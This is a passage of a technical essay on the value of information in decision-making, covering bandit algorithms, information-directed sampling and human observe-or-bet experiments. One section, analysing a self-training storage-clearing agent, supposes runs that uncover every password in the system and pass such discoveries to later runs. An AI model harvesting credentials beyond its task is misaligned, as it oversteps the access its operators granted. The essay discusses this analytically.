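An action can also be valuable because of what it allows the agent to learn next. When a single tip is worth nothing, two independent tips can still be worth something together. In the example above, both tips are favourable with probability 0.16, and the agent's belief that the arm is good then rises to 0.8, which makes the arm worth pulling. In every other case the agent takes the safe arm. The agent's expected reward is 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.548, which is 0.048 more than the 0.5 it would get from the safe arm alone. An agent that valued only one tip at a time would miss this gain because it would never ask for the first tip.

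The full test therefore has to look ahead through every later observation. Write $b$ for the agent's current belief, $b_{a,o}$ for its belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$, and $r(b,a)$ for the action's expected immediate return. The most that the agent can expect over $n$ remaining steps is

$$W_n(b) = \max_a \left\{ r(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_o\left[W_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\right] \right\}, \qquad W_0(b) = 0.$$

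Here the value of information doesn't need its own term, because better-informed beliefs lead to higher values of $W_{n-1}$. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives equations of this kind for search programs, which do many intermediate calculations but are judged only by the quality of their final decision. Solving these equations exactly is usually as hard as the original search, so practical programs use approximations. A common one ranks calculations by value divided by cost. Tuisov shows that this isn't optimal in general, and that when cost and decision quality are in the same units, the program should subtract cost from value instead.

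### How much reward a bit can bring

Information gain is often easier to calculate than the value of the information, and it sets an upper limit on that value. Tuisov derives the limit for any bounded loss, and the version here is for a single later decision with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\theta$ be the unknown state that determines the expected reward of each choice, $p$ the agent's prior belief about $\theta$, and $p_o$ its belief after observing $o$.

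The first step uses the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(p_o, p)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the belief from $p$ to $p_o$ can't change the expected reward of any fixed choice by more than this distance. The choice that is best after the observation therefore has an expected reward under $p_o$ that exceeds its expected reward under $p$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(p_o, p)$. Under $p$ it can't do better than the best choice without the observation. Averaging over observations gives

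$$\text{value of information} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_o\left[\mathrm{TV}(p_o,p)\right].$$

The second step is Pinsker's inequality, which relates this distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p_o \,\|\, p)$, a measure in nats of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It states that $\mathrm{TV}(p_o, p) \leq \sqrt{D(p_o \,\|\, p)/2}$. The average divergence over all observations is exactly the information gain $I$. Since the average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average,

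$$\text{value of information} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_o\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(p_o \,\|\, p)}\right] \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}} .$$

An observation with no information gain therefore has no value. For weak evidence, the bound can be close to the actual value. If an agent earns 1 for guessing a fair coin correctly, a hint that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.1. The hint contains about 0.020 nats, so the bound is just over 0.100. The bound is much looser for the risky arm. A pull gives 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats, so the bound is 0.50, but the information is worth only 0.1 per later round at a safe payoff of 0.5.

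The bound can rule out some actions without a full calculation. Suppose an action reveals a hundredth of a bit, which is about 0.007 nats, and reduces immediate reward by 0.5. The information can add at most 0.059 in reward per later decision, so the agent would need at least nine later decisions to make up the loss, and probably many more.

Gaining information does not guarantee a higher reward. Suppose one of two folders contains 20 gigabytes of deletable files and the other contains none. A coding agent has time to clear only one, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If it guesses, its expected gain is 10 gigabytes. A command that reveals the right folder provides 1 bit of information and raises the expected gain to 20 gigabytes. Another command reveals whether the machine's serial number is odd or even. If the agent considers both equally likely, this command also provides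 1 bit, but the expected gain stays at 10 gigabytes because the answer doesn't help the agent choose a folder.

A natural remedy is to count only information about the best decision. This excludes the serial number, but the ranking can still be badly wrong. Tuisov considers an agent that has to guess whether each of two independent facts is true. The first is true with probability 0.5, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 0.01. The second is true with probability 0.1, and the penalty is 1. Learning the first provides a full bit but reduces the expected penalty by only 0.005. Learning the second provides 0.47 bits and reduces it by 0.1, twenty times as much. An agent that maximised information gain would learn the first. By varying the numbers, Tuisov can make the value of that choice an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available.

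Information and reward can move in opposite directions. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) studies a player who sees the state of the world through a noisy signal, with two parameters controlling the noise. Reducing the noise increases both information and expected reward, but changing both parameters together can sometimes increase the reward while lowering the information. The high $\mathcal{I}(y, E_t)$ that Dodgson and colleagues use to describe an instrumental strategy is therefore necessary for such a strategy but not sufficient.

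### Training data as a source of future reward

Dodgson and colleagues have a second formula, for a planned version of their system that updates its weights continually. A *trajectory* $\tau_t$ is the record of a run, $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights, and $V(\theta, E)$ is the total space that a model with those weights can expect to gain in environment $E$ over some horizon. The value of producing a trajectory is

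$$\mathrm{Value}(\tau_t) = \Delta R(\tau_t) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{E_{t+1}}\left[V(\theta_{t+1},E_{t+1}) - V(\theta_t,E_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of future improvement. This avoids the main flaw in the first inequality, because the model can behave differently after the update. Both versions of the model also face the same environment, so the formula doesn't count benefits from having altered it. The second term does include every kind of improvement that training brings, though. A model that merely learned to format its code properly would score well on it.

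The larger problem is that, in the paper, the second term applies only if the trajectory passes the filter for training data, which requires $\Delta R > 0$. A run that uncovers every password in the system but frees no space never reaches the training data, so the formula gives it a value of zero, the same as a run that does nothing. In the bandit, this filter would exclude every pure test.

Nor does training on successful runs maximise the second term. Let $S(\tau)$ be 1 for a run that passes the filter and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that the model produces that run. The direction in weight space that most quickly raises the chance of success is

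$$\nabla_\theta P(S=1) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[S(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] = P(S=1)\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid S=1\right].$$

The last expectation is the direction a model moves when it learns to imitate its own successes. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) makes this connection for models that train on their own correct answers, and *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it for a broader class of sampling methods. If there are no successes, neither imitation nor the corresponding reinforcement learning update changes the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) filters for successes within the training objective by giving zero weight to any trajectory without a positive reward.

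The match is exact only when the current model produced the data, but Dodgson and colleagues trained on records from earlier versions. The expression also has no term for how well the next model will perform. Training makes successful runs more likely, but it doesn't favour those from which the next model would learn a lot.

Training can therefore reinforce an unrewarded step only as part of a run that later succeeds. Suppose half of all runs begin with a check for writable folders. The check frees no space, but 30% of runs with it succeed, compared with 20% of those without. Among the runs that pass the filter, 60% will contain the check. If the next model imitates those runs faithfully and the success rates stay the same, the share after another round will be 69%. The filter thus selects for a useful information-gathering step if the benefit arrives before the run ends. If the check had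 no effect on success, the filter would not remove it, and its share would stay at half.

A failed first program followed by a successful correction fits this pattern, so the filter doesn't rule out Dodgson and colleagues' explanation of their results. Their broader claim, that repeated updates favour models which preserve their ability to learn, is harder to support. If one kind of run makes the next model better at everything, all the habits in the training data benefit equally, including those that contributed nothing. Competition between lineages could solve this, since those that explored well would outlast the others. In the experiment, however, all three lineages continued to the end regardless of their results.

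The list of recent findings in the exploration prompt can also carry information to later runs without any training. The repaired inequality describes this case, with the list as the observation and the model free to choose a different strategy for each list. If the list includes discoveries from runs that gained no space, a password found in one of them could help the next run succeed, even though the filter discarded the record of how the model found it.

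## Observe or bet: choosing between information and reward

A program in the storage experiment could free space, return an error message and alter files at once, so it is hard to tell whether a model gave up reward for information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards separated the two in *Information versus reward in binary choices* (1966). In each round of their game, one of two lights comes on. The player chooses either to see which one it is and earn nothing, or to bet on one without seeing the result.

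The original game lasted 1,000 rounds. The more frequent light came on with a fixed probability, 0.6 for some players and 0.7 for others. A correct bet won 5 cents and a wrong one lost 5 cents. In this game, observing is a purely instrumental strategy and betting is a purely direct one. The lights come on regardless of what the player does, so observing can earn money only through what the player learns.

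### Twenty rounds with a fixed plan

Suppose the game has 20 rounds and a bet wins or loses 1 point. One light comes on 70% of the time, but the player doesn't know which. On average, a bet on that light earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, a bet on the other loses 0.4, and a blind guess earns 0.

A simple plan is to observe for a fixed number of rounds, then spend the remaining rounds betting on the light that came on more often. If that light is the better one with probability $q$, each bet earns $0.4(2q - 1)$ on average.

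| Observations | Chance of picking the better light | Expected points per bet | Bets left | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.160 | 19 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.227 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.270 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.299 | 13 | 3.9 |

The best strategy is to observe without reward for five of the 20 rounds and bet in the other 15. The first observation sacrifices nothing, because the bet it replaces would have been a blind guess. Later observations sacrifice more, because a better-informed player gives up a more valuable bet. Going from three observations to five gives up two bets worth 0.227 each but improves each of the remaining 15 by 0.042, for a net gain of 0.18. Going from five to seven produces a net loss of 0.15.

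The table leaves out even numbers because a second observation has no value on its own. It either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and neither gives the player a reason to switch. It becomes useful only if a third may follow, as with the pair of tips about the risky arm.

A longer game justifies more observation, but the best number of observations grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds and the same 70% light, the best fixed plan is to observe 37 times.

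### Deciding when to stop

A fixed plan of five observations can waste rounds. If the same light comes on in the first three, two more observations can't change the majority, so the player might as well start betting. Stopping once the majority is settled raises the plan's expected total from 4.04 to 4.40.

Dynamic programming finds the best rule by working backwards from the last round. All the player needs to remember is the lead $d$, the number of times one light has come on more than the other. The probability that the leading light is the better one is

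$$p(d) = \frac{0.7^d}{0.7^d + 0.3^d},$$

which is 0.70 for a lead of one, 0.84 for two and 0.93 for three. Let $g(d) = 0.4(2p(d)-1)$ be the expected points from a bet on the leading light, and $u(d) = 0.7p(d) + 0.3(1-p(d))$ the probability that this light comes on next. With $n$ rounds left and a lead of at least one, the most the player can expect is

$$W_n(d) = \max\left\{ n\,g(d),\;\; u(d)\,W_{n-1}(d+1) + (1-u(d))\,W_{n-1}(d-1) \right\}.$$

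The left-hand option is to bet for the rest of the game, and the right-hand option is to observe once more. At a tie, observing always produces a lead of one, so $W_n(0) = W_{n-1}(1)$.

For 20 rounds, the optimal rule requires less evidence as time runs out. With 14 or more rounds left, the player should observe until one light leads by three. With 5 to 13 left, a lead of two is enough, and with four or fewer, a lead of one. The expected total is 4.72, about 17% more than under the best fixed plan. The player makes 5.7 observations on average, no fewer than under the fixed plan, but makes more of them in games where the early evidence is mixed. In 37% of games, three observations are enough.

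The equation assumes that a player who starts betting never goes back to observing. In a stable world, this restriction doesn't reduce the points a player can expect to earn. A bet reveals nothing, so a player who plans to bet and then observe could observe first and bet with more information. As long as a point counts the same whenever the player earns it, all the observing should come first.

### When the lights can change

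The swap fails if the better light can change, because an observation made now may be out of date by the time of a later bet. *Bipolar disorders and creativity* describes a recent version of the task with blocks of 50 rounds, in which the better light comes on 75% of the time and the lights switch roles once, without warning, between rounds 15 and 35. A player who knew the better light from the start but never checked again would win an average of 0.5 per bet before the switch and lose an average of 0.5 per bet after it, for an expected total of zero if the switch came halfway through.

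Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, model a player who expects this. In each round there is some probability $\alpha$ that the machine draws a new bias at random. If the player is confident to degree $c$ that blue is the better bet, then after $k$ rounds without looking the confidence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1-\alpha)^k .$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, a confidence of 90% falls to 74% after ten rounds. If the player requires 75% before betting, it is time to look again. Observation then comes in a long run at the start and in short checks afterwards. (The model uses the same threshold throughout, so it doesn't lower its standard near the end as the optimal rule for the stable game does.)

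Navarro and Newell ran their model on one stable sequence of 50 rounds and one with a change. The player that assumed stability scored 29 in the stable game and −11 in the changing one. The player that assumed a 5% rate of change scored 21 and 15. Wrongly expecting change therefore lowered the score by 8 points, while wrongly expecting stability lowered it by 26. On those scores, it is better to expect change if the chance of meeting a changing game is above 8/34, or about 24%. That figure is rough because it comes from a single pair of sequences, but it makes sense that wrongly expecting stability is the worse mistake. A player who misses a change keeps losing until the game ends, whereas unneeded checks use up only a few bets.

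### How people play

Tversky and Edwards's participants observed about ten times as often as they should have, according to the summary in *The role of working memory in information acquisition and decision making* (Rakow, Newell and Zougkou, 2010). They also scattered their observations through the game, and many divided their bets between the lights roughly in proportion to how often they had seen each one come on.

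Dividing bets like this, which psychologists call probability matching, wastes most of what the player has learned. Someone who knows that a light comes on 70% of the time and bets on it 70% of the time wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the bets. Always betting on it would win 70%. A player who observed one round and then always bet on whichever light came on would also win 58% on average, so a perfect matcher gains nothing from observing more than one round.

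Rakow and colleagues had 56 psychology students play six games of 100 rounds each, with the frequency of the better light ranging from 55% to 80%. The students observed about 30 rounds per game. For a player who knows how strong the bias is, the best fixed plan is to observe 31 rounds at 55% and 9 at 80%. So the students observed about the right number at 55% and far too many at 80%, though they also had to find out how strong the bias was. Those who stuck to one light in at least one game adjusted better, going from 36 observations at 55% to 21 at 80%. The others averaged between 27 and 34 at every frequency.

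With practice, the students came closer to doing all their observing first. Over the six games, the number of separate runs of observation fell by almost half and the average run roughly doubled in length, but their winnings hardly changed. In a later set of experiments, *Learning and choosing in an uncertain world* (Navarro, Newell and Schulze, 2016), adults who repeated the task several times learned to explore almost optimally, according to the summary in *To observe or to bet?* (Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik, 2024), a study of children and adults.

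Yiu and colleagues tested 75 children aged five to seven and 60 adults in a game of 12 rounds. A kind character hid behind one of two doors, and a player who bet on the right door won a coin. A wrong bet lost nothing. Observing therefore meant giving up more expected reward than in the games with lights, since even a blind guess earned half a coin on average. The better door paid 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, and the researchers described these settings to the players in words, without numbers. They compared the players with an optimal solution for known probabilities and with neural networks, which were trained on many versions of the game and had to estimate the odds during play.

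| Better door pays | Optimal observations | Trained networks | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.88 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2.80 | 1.35 |

Thirty of the children and 25 of the adults never observed, so the rest observed considerably more than the averages in the table. Those who never observed were four in ten of the players, and they observed too little whenever one door was better, so "people observe too much" describes them poorly. The difference between children and adults was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the standard errors published for the children don't match the reported test results, so it would be unwise to rely on the finer comparisons.

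The extra looking didn't bring much reward either. Children won 5.84 coins on average and adults 6.50, while guessing in all 12 rounds would bring 6 and optimal play just under 8 across the three settings. Part of the reason is that children often didn't follow their observations. When the better door paid 75% of the time, children who had looked before betting chose the door with more evidence on only 49% of their bets, compared with 88% for adults.

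### Error, doubt or a taste for information

Some of the extra observing is surely error. It shrinks with practice, and in Rakow and colleagues' experiment, students with higher scores on a reasoning test gathered their information in fewer and longer runs. Small errors in this direction also lose few points. In the 20-round game, making four observations too many loses about 0.5 points, compared with 1.0 for four too few. A player who is unsure of the right number should therefore lean towards more, but this doesn't justify observing ten times too often.

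If participants doubted that the probabilities were fixed, that would explain both how often they observed and when. Tversky and Edwards already had evidence for this explanation. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* (Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants in the 1966 study observed more if they wrongly believed the probabilities could change. Navarro and Newell tested the idea on 108 online workers, who each played five games of 50 rounds with a 70:30 bias. The probabilities stayed fixed in one condition. In the other, the instructions warned of rare changes, and four of the five games included a change.

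Players in the stable condition observed more in the first ten rounds and less afterwards, as the model predicts. In some games, both groups faced exactly the same sequence of lights. In the first game they behaved alike on such a sequence, even though the instructions had warned one group about change. In the third and fifth games they behaved differently, so experience of change had altered their strategy.

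When Navarro and Newell fitted their model to each player, people in the stable condition acted as if changes came in 3.5% of rounds, when the true rate was zero. In the changing condition, they acted as if the rate was 7.5%, when it was 1.6%. Navarro and Newell argue that this caution is sensible, because nobody can be certain of the rate, given that experimenters sometimes lie, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it.

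The argument is good, but the fitted rates are weaker evidence than they look. The model has only one reason to look again after betting, which is that something may have changed. If a player checks out of boredom, curiosity or forgetfulness, the fit will still record a belief in change. The model that best explained adult behaviour in the 2016 experiments has the same ambiguity. As Yiu and colleagues describe it, the player keeps a running tally

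$$e_t = x_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1},$$

where $x_t$ is +1 or −1 for an observation of either side and 0 for a bet, and starts betting when the tally is far enough from zero. The required distance shrinks towards the end of the game. Here $\alpha$ is the share of old evidence that the player drops in each round. Yiu and colleagues call it forgetfulness, but a player with a perfect memory who expected the world to change would discount old evidence too.

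The remaining possibility is that people like knowing the outcome and will give up reward to see it. In *Evidence accumulation or reinforcement learning?*, Baribault, Ironside and colleagues compared 17 models of the task in 2021. The best was a reinforcement-learning model that gave observing a high fixed value, as though seeing the outcome were itself a reward. But a fixed value could also stand in for other motives, and a strong, constant taste for observing is hard to reconcile with the fact that people observe less as they gain experience.

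Horvath and colleagues tested whether people would give up reward to see an outcome. Their 24 participants chose between two shapes, one of which won a point 85% of the time and lost one otherwise, while the other had the reverse odds. The outcome was visible only for the shape on one side of the screen, and the better shape changed every 17 to 23 rounds. People chose the better shape 87% of the time when it was on the visible side, but only 66% of the time when it was on the hidden side, so they were evidently willing to risk points to see a result. But because the odds reversed so often, much of that information was useful, and the experiment doesn't isolate a desire for useless information.

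The 50% setting in Yiu and colleagues' game comes closer. Players still chose to look, even though observing could not help them and they had been told that nobody could tell which door was better. They may have wanted information for its own sake, or they may have suspected that the doors followed a pattern.

Sitting out a bet isn't what people like about observing. Ashby, Rakow and Yechiam (2017), in *'Tis better to choose and lose than to never choose at all*, ran a game in which players saw every outcome whether they bet or not, so observing gave them no extra information. One group could bet or press a button labelled "observe", which paid nothing. For the other group, that button promised zero points for certain. When the gambles lost money on average, the first group still bet 56% of the time and the second 45%. If the "observe" label had any appeal of its own, the first group should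 have bet less than the second.

A taste for information and doubt about stability may also be less separate than they are in the models. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) argues that strategies that seek information instead of immediate reward can cope with change and be less prone to error than finely tuned optimal ones. Someone who likes to check will catch many changes without estimating how often they occur, and will lose reward by checking mainly in games where nothing changes.

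## A bandit with an action that reveals the best option

In Tversky and Edwards's game, an agent using Thompson sampling or upper confidence bounds, the two most popular bandit methods, would never observe. It would bet blindly in every round and win half its bets on average. Both methods consider only actions that might be the best, and observing can't be the best because it always earns nothing. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, use similar examples to argue for a rule, first presented at a conference in 2014, that weighs the reward an action gives up against what it reveals.

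### How the two methods choose

An agent that uses Thompson sampling starts each round by drawing one possible state of the world at random from its current beliefs. It takes the action that would be best in that state, observes the result and updates its beliefs. It therefore picks each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. In the bandit with a safe and a risky arm, it pulls the risky arm with probability 0.2 in every round until it first tries that arm.

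With upper confidence bounds, the agent works out the highest average payoff that is still plausible for each action and takes the action with the highest figure. A common version, UCB1, uses the bound

$$\hat\theta_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\theta_a$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $N_a$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls has a bound of 0.92. An arm that has averaged 0.4 over 10 pulls has a bound of 1.36, so the agent pulls that one. If it keeps disappointing, its bound falls and the agent goes back to the other.

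Suppose the agent knows that some action is never the best. Thompson sampling never picks it, because it isn't the best in any state the agent could draw. Upper confidence bound methods never pick it either, if they use everything the agent knows about how the payoffs are related. In the state where this action has its highest plausible payoff, some other action pays more, so that other action has a higher bound. UCB1 does try each arm once, but it learns nothing about one arm from another because it treats them as unrelated.

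### The revealing action and the sparse problem

In Russo and Van Roy's first example of this failure, one of $K$ ordinary actions pays 1 and the others pay 0, and each of the $K$ is equally likely to be the good one. An additional action, action 0, pays $1/(2k)$ if the good action is number $k$. Action 0 never pays more than 0.5, so it is never the best action, but its payoff reveals which action is. For example, a payoff of 0.1 means that action 5 is the good one.

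With ten ordinary actions, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds try the actions one at a time and fail 4.5 times on average, for an expected regret of 4.5. An agent that starts with action 0 has an expected regret of 0.85. With 100 ordinary actions, the expected regrets are 49.5 and 0.97.

However, choosing action 0 sacrifices no immediate reward in this example. With ten ordinary actions, its average reward is about 0.15, compared with 0.1 for each of the others. Action 0 has the highest expected immediate reward whenever there are at least four ordinary actions, so even an agent that cared only about the next reward would choose it. The two methods therefore pass over an action that is better both now and later. To create a real trade-off, suppose action 0 gives no reward and only reveals which action is good. The agent then gives up an expected reward of 0.1 in the first round,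 and its expected regret is 1 instead of 4.5.

The sparse linear problem has $d$ features, of which one unknown feature produces all the reward. The agent selects a set of features and earns 1 divided by the size of the set if the set contains the right one, and nothing otherwise. Only a single feature can earn the full 1, so Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds test one feature at a time. With 1,024 features, they fail about 512 times on average before finding the right one. An agent that tests half of the remaining candidates in each round finds it in $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ rounds. These tests also sacrifice no expected immediate reward. A larger set is more likely to contain the right feature but earns proportionally less if it does, so every set of remaining candidates has the same expected reward.

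In the published reviews of the 2014 version, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called the sparse problem very artificial. It has no noise, the agent knows that only one feature matters, and without the division by set size, Thompson sampling would select larger sets too. Russo and Van Roy replied that they had kept the problem simple on purpose, and that adding noise would not make it easier for the two methods.

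Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found the same weakness in a problem with noise, where choosing the informative action does sacrifice reward. Three arms have average rewards of 1, 1 − ε and 0, which all depend on the same two unknown numbers. The two good arms depend on them in almost the same way, so pulling those arms reveals little about which is better. Pulling the worst arm measures the number that separates them. In one version, the lowest regret any reliable method can achieve in a long game is about 8 times the logarithm of the number of rounds. Without the worst arm, the multiplier is 2/ε, which is 2,000 if the good arms differ by 0.001.

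Methods based on upper confidence bounds stop pulling the worst arm once it is clearly inferior, and then have to compare the good arms directly. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, in the limit of very long games, this can make the methods' regret arbitrarily many times larger than the optimum, and give a less formal argument that the same happens to Thompson sampling. The worst-case regret of both methods is still close to the lowest possible.

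### Squared regret per bit

*Information-directed sampling* takes both quantities into account. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the expected regret of action $a$ in the current round, and $g(a)$ its information gain about which action is best. The agent chooses a set of probabilities $\pi$ for its actions, with averages $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$, to minimise the *information ratio*

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)} .$$

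It then draws an action with those probabilities. Russo and Van Roy prove that it never needs to randomize among more than two actions, so a program can search through pairs of actions. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) uses the same procedure and takes the action with the lowest expected regret if no action offers information.

In the bandit with a safe arm that pays 0.5 and a risky arm that is good with probability 0.2, the safe arm has an expected regret of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and reveals nothing. The risky arm has an expected regret of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and reveals 0.72 bits. If the agent pulls the risky arm with probability $q$, the ratio is

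$$\Psi(q) = \frac{(0.1 + 0.3q)^2}{0.72\,q} .$$

The ratio is 0.23 at $q = 0.1$, 0.17 at $q = 1/3$ and 0.22 at $q = 1$. It is smallest at $q = 1/3$, so the agent pulls the risky arm with probability 1/3 in each round until it has pulled that arm once. The agent can't always pull the safe arm, because that gives positive regret and no information, and the ratio is then infinite by convention. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) states this convention.

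In the game with ten ordinary actions and a pure test, the test has a regret of 1 and reveals 3.32 bits, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 0.30. An ordinary action has a regret of 0.9 and reveals 0.47 bits, for a ratio of 1.73. The agent takes the test with certainty because the test has the lower ratio.

Information-directed sampling can also gather evidence that won't immediately change the agent's choice. Suppose one coin wins half the time. A second coin wins 75% of the time with probability 0.2, and otherwise wins 25% of the time. A single win raises the second coin's expected payoff only to 0.46, which is still below 0.5, so one toss can't change the agent's choice. The *knowledge gradient*, a method that values an observation by how much it improves the next decision, therefore never tries the second coin. Information-directed sampling tries it a third of the time at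 first, because every toss reduces the uncertainty about which coin is better.

### What the regret bound means

Let $H$ be the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which action is best, and $\bar\Psi$ the average expected information ratio over $T$ rounds. For any policy, Russo and Van Roy prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \leq \sqrt{\bar\Psi\, H\, T} .$$

The proof starts from the definition of the ratio, which makes the expected regret in round $t$ equal to $\sqrt{\Psi_t\, g_t}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these terms sum to at most $\sqrt{\sum_t \Psi_t}\,\sqrt{\sum_t g_t}$. The gains $g_t$ add up to at most $H$ because the agent can't learn more in total than it was uncertain about at the start.

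In the bound, $H$ is the amount of information the agent may need, and the ratio is the squared regret per bit the agent learns. In the game with the pure test, the ratio is 0.30 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so $\bar\Psi T$ is 0.30. Multiplied by 3.32 bits, this gives a bound of 1, which is exactly what the agent loses. In the sparse problem with 1,024 features, the first round's ratio is about 1 when the agent tests half the features and about 89 under Thompson sampling. The ratio also depends on how much one action reveals about the others. With entropy in nats, its lowest value is at most half the number of actions, and at most 1/2 if the agent sees every action's payoff in each round.

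The NeurIPS reviewers asked why the rule squares the regret and why it divides by the information instead of subtracting it. The proof relies on the squaring. Russo and Van Roy answered that this form gives strong bounds and does well in experiments, but that they couldn't claim it was the right one.

Information-directed sampling did well in the paper's simulations, even on ordinary bandits, where pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, its average regret was 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 22.8 for the best method based on upper confidence bounds. The advantage is mostly in typical runs. In the worst 5% of runs, its regret was at least 51.9, compared with 53.9 for Thompson sampling and 47.0 for the upper-confidence-bound method.

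An example in *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) separates the price of the information from the later benefit. It applies different rules to a single choice and then switches them off for the choices that follow:

| Rule for the first choice | Regret from that choice | Regret from the next choice | Regret from the final choice | Sum |
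|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest immediate regret | 0.540 | 0.662 | 0.241 | 1.443 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.646 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.803 |
| Highest information gain | 1.190 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 1.310 |

Information-directed sampling gave up 0.106 at first and saved 0.746 over the next two choices. Maximising information gain gave up another 0.544 and saved only 0.037 more. The extra information might have made up for that loss in a longer sequence, but only after many more choices.

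### Information about the best action

*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) shows why it matters what the information is about. A bandit has three arms that pay 0.6, 0.5 and −1 on average, with equally noisy payoffs. Each arm provides the same amount of information about the bandit as a whole, so an agent that maximises general information gain keeps returning to the third arm. If it divides its pulls evenly, it loses about 0.57 per round compared with always pulling the best arm, for as long as the game lasts. But once the third arm is clearly bad, estimating its payoff more precisely can't change which arm is best. An agent that explores well pulls it a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

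Russo and Van Roy describe a similar waste in a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks a favourite, and the shop earns 1 for the customer's top product, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Showing everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's tastes. Suppose the shop has 100 products and adds a bonus of 0.2 to its reward for each nat of information about those tastes. It would then hide the known favourites for nine rounds to find out what the customer likes next best.

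The ratio gives some protection against this, because showing everything has no regret and so has a ratio of zero whatever kind of information is in the denominator. Russo and Van Roy prove a regret bound for a version that counts information about the whole environment, but $H$ in that bound is the entropy of the whole environment, which can be much larger than the entropy of the best action. Tuisov's example of the two facts shows that counting only information about the best action isn't a complete solution either.

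Leike's alternative, *exploration potential*, is in units of reward. For each possible environment $\nu$, it takes the best policy for that environment, $\pi^*_\nu$, and compares what the policy would really earn there, $V_\nu$, with what the agent currently expects it to earn, $\hat V$. It then averages the differences using the agent's beliefs $w$:

$$\mathrm{EP} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\left| V_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu} - \hat V^{\pi^*_\nu} \right| .$$

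For a single round with the safe and risky arms, exploration potential is 0.2 × |1 − 0.2| + 0.8 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.16, and it falls to zero once the agent has tried the risky arm. The information gained is worth only 0.1 per round, so exploration potential doesn't directly measure how much reward the agent should give up to get it. Leike proves that an agent can learn to act optimally if its exploration potential goes to zero. The converse also holds under a condition that rules out near-ties between policies. In a test with four arms, an agent that always tried to reduce its exploration potential overtook UCB1 after 10,000 steps but never caught up with Thompson sampling. Leike warns that this strategy is generally poor at earning reward in more complex environments.

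### How far the rule is from the optimum

Information-directed sampling looks only one step ahead and ignores how many rounds remain. In the observe-or-bet game with a 70% light, it always observes until one light leads by two, even in the last round. If a light leads by one in that round, observing earns nothing, while betting on that light would earn 0.16 on average. With the safe and risky arms, the agent plays the safe arm for an average of two rounds before trying the risky one. In a long game, this delay raises its expected regret from 0.4 to 0.6.

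Looking only one step ahead is a bigger problem when the agent needs several uninformative steps to reach an informative one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a long chain of positions with a reward at one unknown end. Near the middle, no single step reveals anything, so an agent that considers only the information from its next step has no reason to head for either end. Thompson sampling works here if the agent draws one possible world and follows the best plan for it throughout an attempt, but if it makes a new draw at every step, it keeps changing direction.

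The calculations can also be slow. In Russo and Van Roy's tests with ten arms, a decision took 11 milliseconds, while Thompson sampling took 0.025. With 70 arms it took 186 milliseconds, and Thompson sampling was about as fast as before. In larger problems nobody can calculate the information gain exactly, so programs estimate it from samples or use a simpler substitute. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) proposes asking language models to score each action's regret and information gain.

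Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, compared the rule with the exact optimum on problems with two coins and two possible states of the world. They study a family of rules that minimise

$$\frac{\Delta^{1/\alpha}}{I^{1/\alpha - 1}}, \qquad I = (1-\gamma)H + \gamma g .$$

The standard rule has $\alpha = 1/2$. At $\alpha = 1$ the agent considers only immediate regret, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it minimises regret, rather than squared regret, per unit of information. The extra term in $I$ adapts the rule to discounting, so an agent with $\gamma = 0$ ignores information.

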